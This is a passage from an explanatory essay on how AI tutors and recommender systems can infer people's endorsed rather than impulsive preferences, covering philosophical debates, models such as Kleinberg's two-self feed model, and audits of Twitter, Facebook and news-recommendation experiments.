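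They allow that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to pick the cheapest, and it's reasonable to assume they would rather pay less. The student's choice is different because, even if she knew precisely how many marks she would gain and how much sleep she would lose by using hints, she might have no settled view of how much sleep a mark is worth. Her answer could then depend on whether she was thinking about the exam or about sleep, without either answer being a mistake.

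If this is right, a different standard may be needed. Sugden's *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* (2015) makes a similar criticism of economics. In 2004, Sugden had proposed judging arrangements by opportunity, meaning people's ability to get whatever they turn out to want, whether or not their wants are consistent. An assistant that made hints and full solutions equally visible would do well by this standard, while one that hid its tutoring mode would do badly even if the student never complained.

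The difficulty comes when she asks on Sunday for full solutions to be locked on weeknights. The lock gives her an extra option on Sunday but removes one on Monday. A maker who counts opportunities still has to decide whether she should be able to undo the lock on Monday night, and so still faces the conflict between her Sunday and Monday wishes.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose work Infante and colleagues had also criticized, replied that their objection fails because purified preferences don't require an inner agent. He gives the example of someone who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it, and regrets each binge afterward. Hausman says we can tell from these facts that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were rational. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answered that the example makes sense only if one assumes an inner agent.

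Hausman's argument is the stronger one here when a person's other attitudes all agree. The student signed up for calculus to learn it, plans each Sunday to use hints, and regretted copying when she sat Friday's quiz. These are facts about the actual student, and together they make a good case that she disavows the copying. They help much less with a close question, such as whether she should get two hints or three before the full solution. Hausman does not claim that sound reasoning always produces a ranking, and on a question like that she may have no endorsed preference.

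Bernheim and Rangel have a separate reply, which is that they define what is better directly by choice and so need no hidden preferences. Bernheim does the same in later work. Infante and colleagues still count excluding suspect situations as a kind of purification. But their criticism does not defeat Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which was never meant to rank every pair of options. It applies more strongly to a system maker who keeps excluding situations until only one answer is left.

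### Why the higher desire should have authority

Frankfurt's theory has its own problem, because a second-order desire is still a desire. If the student's wish for a finished solution counts only when she approves of it, her wish to be someone who prefers hints seems to need her approval too, since it might come from a perfectionism she would like to be rid of. A third-order desire could provide that approval, but it would then need approval from a fourth.

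The same regress appears if choices replace desires. If the student were asked to choose which of her choices should count, Bernheim and Rangel observe, she would have to answer on Sunday or earlier. Her answer would itself be a choice made in advance, so it could not show that choices made in advance are better. She could be asked to choose again between that answer and the Monday request, but this process has "no logical stopping point".

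In reply, Frankfurt stopped relying on the level of the desire. In his later articles, as Scanlon describes them, he focuses on whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with some of her higher-order attitudes rather than others. Frankfurt compared this to checking a sum. Someone who has added a column of figures twice could keep checking forever, but can reasonably stop once she no longer doubts the result. Similarly, the student could stop examining her wish for hints if she had considered where it came from and had no desire to change it.

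This explains how reflection can end without an endless series of approvals. It doesn't show that the result is well founded, because a person can be wholehearted out of ignorance. If the student had never seen her quiz results broken down by the kind of help she used, she might wholeheartedly favor copying. Frankfurt's standard therefore works better when combined with Harsanyi's requirement of information. Scanlon also notes that Frankfurt's purpose shifted from asking when a desire is a person's own to describing an ideal of psychic health. Many people fall short of that ideal, probably including a student who changes her mind every week.

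### When reflection repeats what others expect

A calm and well-informed judgement may still come from someone else's expectations. Sen and Williams write in their introduction that people under an oppressive regime may not desire freedom because of inexperience, social conditioning or a lack of courage. The student's case is much milder, but she may sincerely believe she wants hints because her parents and teachers have always praised that kind of effort. This differs from giving a respectable answer to a survey, because she would give the same answer in private.

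One reply is to treat such pressure as another distortion to remove. Hausman's list of flaws that make preferences a poor guide to welfare, which Infante and colleagues quote, includes conformity alongside inattention and addiction. This approach works for a student who would drop her wish for hints once she learned that nobody would think less of her. But it can't mean removing every social influence, since her interest in mathematics and the language she reflects in also came from other people. A more workable test is whether she keeps the wish after she has thought about where it came from and has nothing to lose by giving it up.

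Her weeknight choices need the same scrutiny. If the course is graded on a curve, social pressure also affects her Monday request, possibly more than her Sunday plan. It would be inconsistent to discount only the Sunday plan for that reason.

### What a designer has to specify

Anyone who builds an assistant to serve endorsed preferences has to decide what the student should know before her judgement counts. She would need to know about the tutoring mode and see how her quiz results varied with the kind of help she used. She should probably also have tried working from hints late at night. The choice of facts influences what she endorses. A summary that showed her marks but not her hours of sleep would favor hints, and one that showed only the time she saved would favor finished solutions.

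The designer also has to choose when to ask and what to ask about. Sunday is calmer, but no moment is entirely neutral, as with the snacks chosen before or after lunch. The question should at least describe the situation the answer will apply to, including the late hour and the deadline. If her Sunday and Monday answers still differ, the designer needs a reason to follow one of them besides its fitting the product better.

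The student's answer should be free of pressure from the company as well as from parents and classmates. A firm has a financial interest in her answer if it earns more when she returns every night, or if a short hint costs it less to produce than a full solution. It should not use the wording of the question or the default setting to push her toward the answer it prefers. If her tutor can read what she says, she may also tailor her answer to the tutor. The assistant can't change the grading curve, so a designer should not treat a choice she makes under it as proof of what she would want without it.

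Finally, she needs to be able to change her mind. Lazar and colleagues propose that recommenders built on language models should keep a description of each user's preferences that can be inspected and corrected. The student's might read "hints first for calculus, full solution after an attempt", with the date she approved it. The designer would still have to decide when a correction takes effect. If she can delete the line with one tap at eleven at night, her Monday preference will usually decide what she gets. But allowing deletion only on Sundays would leave her stuck with the line on a Tuesday when she has already solved the problem on paper and only wants to check her work.

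## What behavior alone can and cannot show

Researchers have proposed several ways to infer endorsed preferences from behavior alone, which would spare system makers the difficulties of asking people about them. These methods can succeed only when people who endorse different things leave different logs, which often isn't the case.

### Two selves and one session length

Kleinberg and colleagues model the conflict between an impulsive self and a reflective one. A user goes through a feed one item at a time. While her reflective self is interested, each item gives her an average benefit of *v*. Each item also takes time that would be worth *W* if she spent it on something else. After each item she remains interested with probability *q*; otherwise, later items in the session give her no benefit.

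Her impulsive self ignores all of this. With probability *p*, the item she has just seen appeals to it, and she moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, her reflective self decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness", after food that makes people want one more bite.

A session then has two parts. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. Since she has a 1 − *q* chance of losing interest after each item, this part lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, just as rolling a die until a six comes up takes six rolls on average. Each of these items leaves her better off by *v* − *W*.

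In the second part she has had enough, but she can leave only when an item fails to hook her impulsive self. The chance of one extra item is *p*, the chance of at least two is *p*², and so on, which adds up to *p*/(1 − *p*) extra items on average. Each costs her *W* and gives her nothing. Adding the two parts together gives:

Expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Expected welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

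Welfare here means the reflective self's net benefit. She knows roughly how her visits tend to go, so she stays away if her expected welfare is negative, in which case both figures are zero. The table shows some results for *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Chance that an item hooks her (*p*) | Chance that she stays interested (*q*) | Average session | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 items | 5 |
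| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 items | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 items | 1 |
| 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 items | 0 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 items | 10 |

When *p* and *q* are both 0.8, for example, she sees five items she wants and four she doesn't, so her welfare is 5 − 4 = 1.

Suppose a platform keeps every change that makes sessions longer. If the changes it tries only make the content more moreish, sessions will grow from five items to ten, and each step will look like an improvement. At ten items, the user gets nothing out of her visits. If *p* goes any higher, she quits and her sessions drop to zero items. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the content that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with zero welfare. Yet sessions also average ten items when *p* is 0 and *q* is 0.9, and in that case she is glad of all ten. The platform can't tell from the average length which of these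 users it has.

The full distribution of session lengths would distinguish those two cases, because sessions vary more when her interest alone determines when she stops. But it doesn't solve the problem in general, because swapping *p* and *q* doesn't change that distribution. If *v* is 4, *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.8, sessions average six items and her welfare is 14. Swapping *p* and *q* lowers her welfare to 2.

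Removing every moreish item would also be a mistake, because such items are often more enjoyable on reflection too. Suppose *v* rises with *p*, so that *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*, while *q* stays at 0.8. As *p* rises and sessions get longer, the user's welfare climbs from 5 when *p* is 0 to a peak of 6 when *p* is 0.5. Beyond that point, longer sessions are a sign of falling welfare, which reaches zero when *p* is about 0.9 and sessions average more than 13 items.

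Engagement can be a misleading measure of welfare even when nobody has a self-control problem. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. If *p* is 0, *q* is 0.9 and *v* is only 1.2, sessions average ten items and welfare is 2, compared with five items and a welfare of 5 in the first row of the table. An assistant that spread an explanation over ten exchanges when three would do could also produce longer sessions and lower welfare. But if nothing on a platform is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing session length comes close to maximizing welfare.

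The model's most important assumption is that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden would object, and anyone who counts the pleasure of the extra items would put the user's welfare above zero in the ten-item case. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the items in a feed are independent and that using the feed doesn't change what the user likes.

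They also assume that she can judge fairly well whether a visit will be worth it. This seems generous, since participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment slightly underestimated their future use and mostly failed to act on what they knew about their own habits. A user who is too optimistic may keep visiting after her welfare has turned negative, and then the platform wouldn't even have her departure as a warning.

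Other kinds of behavior can help. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest counting visitors as well as measuring how long they stay, because if visitors become fewer while sessions become longer, the content has probably become more moreish. A platform could also insert a suggested break into the feed, giving people who are there only on impulse a chance to leave, while those who are still interested will carry on. If many people leave right after a break, that suggests impulse had been keeping them there. But the designer has to assume already that a break gives people back control, since they might have left only because it annoyed them.

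### Goals and errors that fit the same behavior

The problem extends beyond session lengths. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023) distinguish predicting what people will do from inferring the state of mind behind it. They compare behavioral data to sonar. A submarine's crew can time an echo, but to calculate the distance to an object they must also know how fast sound travels in the water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. They would still need to know that speed however many echoes they recorded. Similarly, inferring the student's wishes from a larger log of her requests would still require knowing how her wishes lead to them.

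*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) states the difficulty most generally. It describes a person by a goal and a planner. The goal assigns a score to every action in every situation. The planner, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes as well as her good reasoning, turns the goal into behavior. An observer sees only the behavior and tries to infer the goal from it.

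Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any behavior and any goal, some planner would turn that goal into that behavior. The proof takes one line, because one such planner produces the observed behavior whatever the goal is. So the student's weeknight requests fit many accounts of her. She may want to get to bed and be acting sensibly. She may want to learn calculus but have a present bias. She may want nothing and type her requests by reflex. She may want to learn as little as possible but always choose as someone with the opposite aim would.

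A preference for simple explanations isn't enough to rule out the last two accounts, even though nobody would take them seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes its goal and planner. Every account has to contain enough information to reproduce the behavior, so none can be much shorter than a bare description of that behavior. The reflex account is little more than that description plus a line giving every outcome a score of zero, so it is about as simple as an account can be.

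Reversing the goal doesn't add much length either. In a program for the account in which the student wants to learn, putting one minus sign in front of the goal and another in front of the planner leaves the predicted behavior the same, because the two signs cancel out. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a goal from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible account is longer than the reflex one because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Their results apply to languages that can briefly express basic operations, such as reversing a sign.

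More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, including when someone asks her a question. On that assumption, the student's Sunday remark and anything she tells her tutor are more behavior. Treating a calm answer as better evidence of what she wants than a late-night request requires what they call a normative assumption, which no observation can establish. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share such assumptions, because people routinely judge one another's motives and often agree.

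The problem also arises when both accounts are plausible. The woman in bed with her phone chose scrolling, worth 6 to her, over sleep. An observer could explain this by saying that sleep is worth 10 to her but present bias halves that value, or that sleep is worth 5 and she has no present bias. Both accounts predict the same choice that night.

Knowing what the user had planned a day earlier would help explain her behavior, but only if her tastes are the same on both days and she plans sincerely. Someone who enjoys making virtuous plans would also scroll after planning to sleep. Researchers who estimate present bias assume that such possibilities don't apply, usually with good reason.

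The result shows that an observer has to assume something, but Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions will be enough. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point to a case where this worked. People tend to click on search results near the top of the page, even when better ones appear lower down. Researchers measured this tendency by tracking people's eye movements, and search engineers used the findings to improve their rankings. The engineers understood this one error well enough to correct for it without a full account of what searchers wanted.

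### Quick returns and lasting ones

One possible assumption is that people keep coming back to things they value, while the pull of an impulse soon fades. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, in *System-2 Recommenders*, build a method on this idea. They ignore clicks and viewing time when estimating what a user values, and look instead at when she returns. Their formula for the rate at which she opens an app at time *t* is:

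λ(*t*) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁*e*^(−β₁(*t* − *t*′)) + α₂β₂*e*^(−β₂(*t* − *t*′))]

The background rate, μ (mu), covers visits unrelated to earlier ones. The sum runs over all her earlier sessions, each at a time *t*′. Each session prompts an average of α₁ further visits on impulse and α₂ because it was worthwhile. The two betas, which are unrelated to the beta of present bias, determine how fast these effects fade. The method assumes that β₁ is larger than β₂, so the impulsive effect fades faster. In most of their simulations, Agarwal and colleagues set β₁ to 4 and β₂ to 1. With these values, the impulsive effect falls to about 2% of its initial strength after one unit of time, and the worthwhile effect falls to 37%.

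Because sessions differ in content, the method can estimate the two effects separately. Suppose a user returns several times within hours of watching celebrity gossip and then stays away for days, but returns a little more often all week after watching cooking lessons. The method would put gossip in her profile of impulsive tastes and cooking in her profile of worthwhile ones. A recommender could then rank items by the second profile alone.

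Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will recover both profiles if the two effects fade at different speeds, the sessions cover a wide enough range of content, and what the app shows does not depend on when the user visited before. Most personalized feeds break the last condition because they update after every visit.

The researchers tested the method only on simulated users who followed the formula exactly. It recovered the two profiles well when β₁ was 4 and β₂ was 1, but badly when the two speeds were equal. A recommender that mixed the profiles, as the researchers suppose engagement does, delivered only about half the achievable benefit even when the profiles conflicted only slightly. The test of different speeds used about a million sessions from a single simulated user, which someone who opened an app ten times a day would need around 280 years to produce. The researchers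 suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, which would be necessary in practice.

Even with unlimited data, the proof shows only that the method can tell a fast effect from a slow one. Calling the slow effect "utility" is a further assumption, and habit is a good reason to doubt it. Habits like those in the *Digital Addiction* experiment can last for weeks whether or not people approve of them, and the method would count a lasting habit as something the user values. It would make the same mistake about someone who keeps returning only because of a social trap.

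Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out long-term addiction. They cite evidence that people who get more out of a service are also more likely to keep using it, and they expect their method to be, on average, a better guide than engagement, even if it is only roughly right. That may be true of a video site, but it's less convincing for the calculus student, who returns on Monday because her next problem set is due. If hints taught her to solve problems on her own, she might need the assistant less often, and under this method her less frequent visits would count against the hints.

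### Using one trusted signal to interpret the rest

Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest comparing people's more deliberate actions with their less deliberate ones, and describe an audit of Facebook where this was informative. The main feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of a different race in the United States, or a different religion in India, even after researchers accounted for the user's interest in the content. Users said they valued posts from both groups of friends about equally. The tool that suggests new friends, where people choose more deliberately, didn't show the same bias. The auditors attribute the feed's bias to its having learned from quick, automatic reactions.

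Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, go further and use one deliberate action to interpret the others. They studied Twitter notifications, which users could mark "See less often". They assumed that nobody who does this values the notification, and used that assumption to estimate how likely someone who clicks, replies or lingers is to value it.

As a simplified example, suppose people value half of their notifications. They reply to 10% of all notifications, but to only 2% of the ones they mark "See less often". If the marked notifications are typical of the ones people don't value, the reply rate for valued notifications must be 18% to bring the overall rate to 10%. Nine out of ten replies would then go to notifications that people value.

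The same arithmetic gives wrong results for clicks. People often click on a notification to see what it is before deciding they want fewer like it. Suppose they click on 40% of all notifications but on 60% of those they mark. The calculation implies that they click on only 20% of the notifications they value, and that a click lowers the chance that someone values a notification from 50% to 25%. If the gap were large enough, the calculation would produce a negative probability.

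Milli and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied the method to three days of data on millions of users. Their simplest model gave negative values for almost every behavior. A second model included the fact that some actions require others, such as opening a notification before replying to it. It gave a 0.32 probability that someone values a notification they clicked on. The researchers then realized that people tend to click before choosing "See less often", although they don't have to. When they added this connection to the model, the probability for a click rose to 0.65. The probabilities for other behaviors were 0.77 for watching a video, 0.84 for following a link and 0.93 for replying.

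These results are plausible, but they depend on more than the one trusted signal. The researchers also had to estimate how often people click on notifications they value and on ones they don't. They compared notifications Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had picked, and assumed that people valued none of the random ones and half of the others. They call this approach rough and warn that it can mislead. If the algorithm was designed to get clicks, its picks would attract more clicks for reasons unrelated to value, and the new measure would retain some of the bias it was supposed to remove.

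Milli and colleagues chose the third model because its results matched their expectations, for instance that marking a tweet as a favorite is a better sign of value than clicking on it. They did not compare the results with what users said they valued, though they recommend doing so. This matters for replies, which the model rates as one of the stronger signs of value, even though the paper begins by noting that people sometimes reply because they are angry. In the model, anger lowers the estimated value of a reply only if angry repliers also tend to press "See less often".

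The method is also limited by the signal it relies on. Users press "See less often" when something irritates or bores them in the moment. Someone who enjoys gossip at night and regrets it later won't press the button while reading. The button is therefore probably better at detecting annoyances than habits that users disavow. The student's assistant could instead have a button labeled "This gave away too much", which she might press while reviewing the week's problems after Friday's quiz. Her occasional judgments, combined with other students', could then help interpret many log entries that nobody had judged.

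### Separating temptation from enrichment

The two-self model concerns how long people stay, but the student's difficulty is with which kind of help she picks. *Recommendation and Temptation*, by Anwar and colleagues, models this kind of choice by giving each item two qualities, enrichment and temptation. Enrichment is whatever the person really wants from the item, and temptation is its immediate pull. People weigh both when they choose an item and again when they rate it afterward. The central assumption is that enrichment carries more weight in ratings than in choices, because rating usually takes more thought.

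Suppose a finished solution has an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 8 for the student, while a hint has an enrichment of 6 and a temptation of 2. If enrichment gets a quarter of the weight when she chooses, and temptation gets the rest, the solution scores 6.5 and the hint scores 3, so she asks for the solution. If enrichment gets three-quarters of the weight when she rates, the solution scores 3.5 and the hint scores 5. A recommender that learned only from her choices would give her solutions, while one that also had her ratings could infer from the gap that solutions tempt her.

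The gap by itself shows which way to correct her choices, but not how far. Ratings still contain some temptation, so her true ranking lies beyond them, by an amount that depends on weights nobody observes. This uncertainty doesn't affect the student's comparison, since the hint is already ahead in her ratings, but it could change the result of a close one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan similarly argue that, for automatic behavior in general, giving more weight to more deliberate actions reduces bias without eliminating it, and that reducing it further requires a mathematical model of how the bias works. Anwar and colleagues supply such a model, in which a few underlying characteristics of people and items determine both enrichment and temptation.

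Anwar and colleagues also consider what people would do if they ignored the recommendation. Recommending only the most enriching items can backfire if nobody chooses them. Someone who would otherwise gamble online probably won't stop to watch an informational video about language models, but might watch a popular science show. If the alternative is better than anything on the platform, such as studying for an exam, they would recommend the dull informational video in the hope that the viewer goes back to studying. Under their model, the best policy is always to recommend the item that gives the person the most enrichment on average, counting both the chance that she takes it and what she would do if she didn't.

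In simulations with 1,000 users, this policy gave people more enrichment than recommending by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. When the platform's items were generally better than the alternatives, click-based recommendations did better than ratings-based ones because they kept people away from those alternatives. So a system that ignored temptation could serve its users worse than one that exploited it.

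Anwar and colleagues then used real film ratings from the website MovieLens. The site has no record of which recommended films people passed over, so the researchers simulated those choices. They also assumed that the ratings reflected enrichment alone. Their policy again did best, but the simulated viewers behaved according to the researchers' model, so the test can't show whether real people do.

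The method's central assumption might not hold for an assistant. The student gave two solutions a thumbs-up within seconds of receiving them, in the same mood in which she had asked for them. Temptation may have influenced those ratings as much as it influenced the requests, which would leave no difference between them for the method to use. Ratings she gave after Friday's quiz would probably suit the method better.

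### Choices that fit a pattern

A more recent method uses a language model to judge which choices in a log to trust. *More Than What Was Chosen* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2026) defines a coherent preference as a preference for items that fit logically with a person's past behavior. In its example, someone who always watches romance and fantasy films watches an action film, perhaps because another member of the household was using the account or because the film was on promotion. A recommender that gives this choice the same weight as the others may start suggesting action films the person doesn't want.

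Park and colleagues built their training data from Amazon reviews. For each customer, they took the purchase history, the next product the customer bought and two random products the customer hadn't bought. A language model wrote a reason for recommending each of the three and scored how well it fit the history, from 1 to 7. The model's scores agreed fairly well with human scores. In 32% to 40% of cases, depending on the type of product, at least one of the random products scored higher than the one the customer had bought.

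Park and colleagues then trained a second language model to recommend products and explain its recommendations. Ordinary training of this kind teaches a model to favor what the customer bought over everything else. Their training still ranked the purchase first, but gave it a smaller advantage when it fit the customer's history poorly and a larger one when it fit well. They also taught the model to prefer whichever of the two random products fit the history better.

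For all five types of product, the resulting recommender ranked the customer's actual next purchase first more often than any of about 20 other systems. For industrial and scientific products it did so 12.2% of the time, compared with 7.6% for the next best system. In a live test on a commercial service, people clicked on 15.0% of its recommendations, compared with 9.3% for an older system. Part of that gain probably came from showing people reasons, since a simpler language model that also gave reasons reached 13.6%. Purchases rose from 2.0% of recommendations under the older system to 2.6%.

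These are good results for a shop, and they suggest that removing odd choices from a log makes it more useful. But all of these measures are themselves choices, clicks or purchases. The method assumes that a person's usual behavior is closer to what she wants than her exceptions are. That is reasonable for accidents that follow no pattern, such as a borrowed account or a gift. But a disavowed habit is part of her usual behavior, so the method would probably strengthen it.

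In the student's week, Wednesday's request for feedback on her own attempt stands out. It would probably get a low score for coherence, and training would give it less weight. Anyone's first attempts to change a habit would look just as out of place. The scores might differ if the language model also read her Sunday remark, because her late-night requests would then be the ones that didn't fit. But the correction would come from something she had said, and someone would still have to decide that the remark should count for more than the requests.

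## What experiments on feeds and recommendations found

Inferring what people endorse from a usage log requires an assumption that isn't in the log. Several research teams have therefore asked people about the items in their feeds and compared the answers with how the platform ranked those items. Others have changed what people see and measured how they respond. People's behavior and answers often differ in these experiments, but how much they differ depends heavily on the content and the question asked.

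### An audit of Twitter

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied whether Twitter (now X) showed users tweets they wanted to see. Twitter ranked tweets by how likely it predicted a user was to engage with them, such as by replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown them under this ranking, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter, with yes, no and indifferent as the possible answers.

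The newest tweets provide a baseline, because a feed full of angry tweets might only reflect a user's decision to follow angry people. The question about each tweet is also needed, because the baseline can't show whether a user who follows a mild-mannered account wants to see mainly its angriest posts.

Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking than with the chronological one. If time spent were a good guide to what users wanted, they should have clearly preferred the tweets that the engagement-based ranking picked. The researchers scored each yes as 1, each no as −1 and indifference as 0. In the preprint version, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report that the engagement-ranked tweets averaged 0.526 and the chronological ones 0.507. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much users' average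 scores vary. Among political tweets, the engagement-ranked ones scored lower, averaging 0.465 against 0.519, a difference of 0.18 SD.

Both differences are small, and users wanted most of the tweets in either set. Still, a ranking that kept people on the site longer showed them hardly any more of what they said they wanted, and slightly less when the tweets were political.

The two sets differed more in tone. Users rated the people who wrote the engagement-ranked tweets as 0.47 SD angrier, or 0.75 SD angrier when the tweets were political. They also found these tweets more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, and felt worse about their own opponents after reading them. But they reported more happiness as well as more anger, sadness and anxiety, so the ranking did not favor only upsetting tweets.

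Predicted engagement may not fully explain which tweets appeared in the ranked set. Tweets by Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared in it 1,387 times, nearly five times as often as those of any other account. During the study, the news site Platformer alleged that Twitter had deployed code to boost Musk's tweets, which Musk denied.

### Ranking the same tweets by what users said

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets of the roughly 20 each person had rated, breaking ties at random. The average score rose to 0.89, but it was bound to rise because the researchers used the same answers to pick the tweets and to grade them.

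The table compares three ways of ranking tweets against chronological order, in standard deviations (SDs). The last column shows a variant that took half a point off any tweet hostile to political opponents.

| | Twitter's ranking | Stated preference | Stated preference, hostile tweets marked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger of authors | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Happiness of readers | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
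| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |

Ranking by stated preference removed most of the anger and partisanship that Twitter's ranking had added. It did this almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other side of politics, including tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents still made up 33% of political tweets, compared with 34% under Twitter's ranking. The researchers found no significant difference between the two rankings in how readers felt about either side afterward.

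The variant in the last column halved the share of attacks on the reader's opponents, to 17%, without giving users fewer of the tweets they wanted. Its half-point penalty is too small to push a tweet a user wanted below one she was indifferent to, so it only affects the order of tweets she rated equally, and many tweets had the same score. Coarse answers such as yes and no produce many ties, which the designer can break at random or in favor of some other goal, such as civility.

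The simulated feed drew on only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had chosen for engagement. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, a more recent study by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), compared X users' feeds with their personal values, with broadly similar results. According to *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from the research institute Stanford HAI, 715 users completed a survey covering 19 values, from humility to hedonism. X's algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that fit them, apparently because people engage more with what they disagree with.

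That is a less direct test than asking people about each tweet. In the dataset that Chen and colleagues analyzed, people's general priorities poorly predicted how they rated particular AI responses, and the same may be true of posts. For example, someone who values tradition might also want to read arguments against it.

### Biases people endorse and biases they don't

In the Twitter audit, asking people what they wanted produced a more one-sided political feed. By contrast, *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) found a bias related to race and religion in Facebook's main feed that did not appear in users' own answers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also describe this audit.

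Agan and colleagues have some evidence that automatic reactions caused the bias. Facebook users reported behaving more automatically when scrolling through posts than when using the tool that suggests new friends, which showed no detectable bias. In a laboratory experiment, algorithms trained on more automatic behavior were also more biased. The Facebook comparison is weaker evidence by itself because the two tools differ in other ways. For example, the feed ranks posts from existing friends, while the other tool ranks people the user has not yet added.

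The two audits suggest that replacing clicks with considered answers removes a bias only if people don't endorse it. Facebook users who scrolled past posts from friends of another race didn't say they wanted fewer of them, but Twitter users said they wanted fewer tweets from the other party. Milli and colleagues infer that favoring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate preference.

Another possible explanation is that people are more embarrassed to admit a racial preference than a political one. If so, some of the Facebook answers reflected what people thought was acceptable to say rather than what they wanted. The difference in content may also matter, because a tweet from the other party may be an attack on the reader, while vacation photos from a friend of any religion are not.

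If the deliberate explanation is right, a designer can't count on endorsed preferences to make a feed less divisive. A person could reflect calmly, with all the relevant facts, and still want to hear mostly from her own side. Someone who objected to giving her that feed would have to appeal to its effects on other people or to facts she had overlooked.

### Choosing a feed for somebody else

Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news chose politically mixed feeds in a study by Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much they wanted such content in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources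 than to low-quality ones, but did not engage significantly more with the high-quality sources.

Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 of these people after excluding anyone whose answers and behavior agreed, so the study can't show how common such gaps are. They also defined a gap broadly, counting any participant who engaged with low-quality news and then gave that kind of content one coin or less. Ten coins split evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each, so someone with almost no preference between the posts could qualify.

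The interviews are more useful for what people said and did when they had time to think. One participant recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then getting many similar ones. Each interviewee picked one of three invented characters, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative, and built a news feed for that character from 15 posts. These feeds put trustworthy sources near the top and resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than random orderings did. They were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking, but both used the same deliberately balanced set of posts.

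The researchers take this as a sign that ranking by stated preference need not create echo chambers. That may be too hopeful, because the participants were deciding what someone else ought to see. This design was sensibly meant to relieve them of the pressure to make their own tastes look respectable, but people may recommend variety to others more readily than they would choose it for themselves. Similarly, the calculus student would probably recommend hints to a classmate more firmly than she would ask for them herself.

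### Actual and ideal recommendations

None of these studies gave people a feed based on their stated preferences and then asked how they felt. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) did something similar with a single news article in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*.

The researchers began by showing 898 people 52 posts about news articles. For each article, people indicated how much they would want to read it now and how much they would want to save it for later. They also rated how much they "actually" wanted to read it and how much they would "ideally" want to. The researchers used these data to train two models, which took a person's reactions to 42 of the articles and predicted their preferences among the remaining ten. One model predicted actual preferences, and the other predicted ideal ones.

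In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to the 42 posts. The researchers then recommended the article with the highest predicted actual preference to some of them, the one with the highest predicted ideal preference to others, and a random article to the rest. The two models often recommended different articles. For example, the model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the model of actual preferences was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two recommendations differed.

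| | Actual | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

All figures except those for choosing the article are averages on a seven-point scale. People who received ideal recommendations also said they would pay about 19% more per month for the service. Random recommendations did worse than both kinds on every measure.

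For the percentages in the first row, participants chose between the recommended article and one the researchers would pick at random from ten. So 60% of those offered their predicted ideal article chose the random pick. Khambatta and colleagues then had everyone read the recommended article regardless of their choice, which kept the comparison fair. On a real site, people could skip it, so fewer would have read the ideal article and gained from it. Anwar and colleagues raise this problem with recommending enriching items that people turn down.

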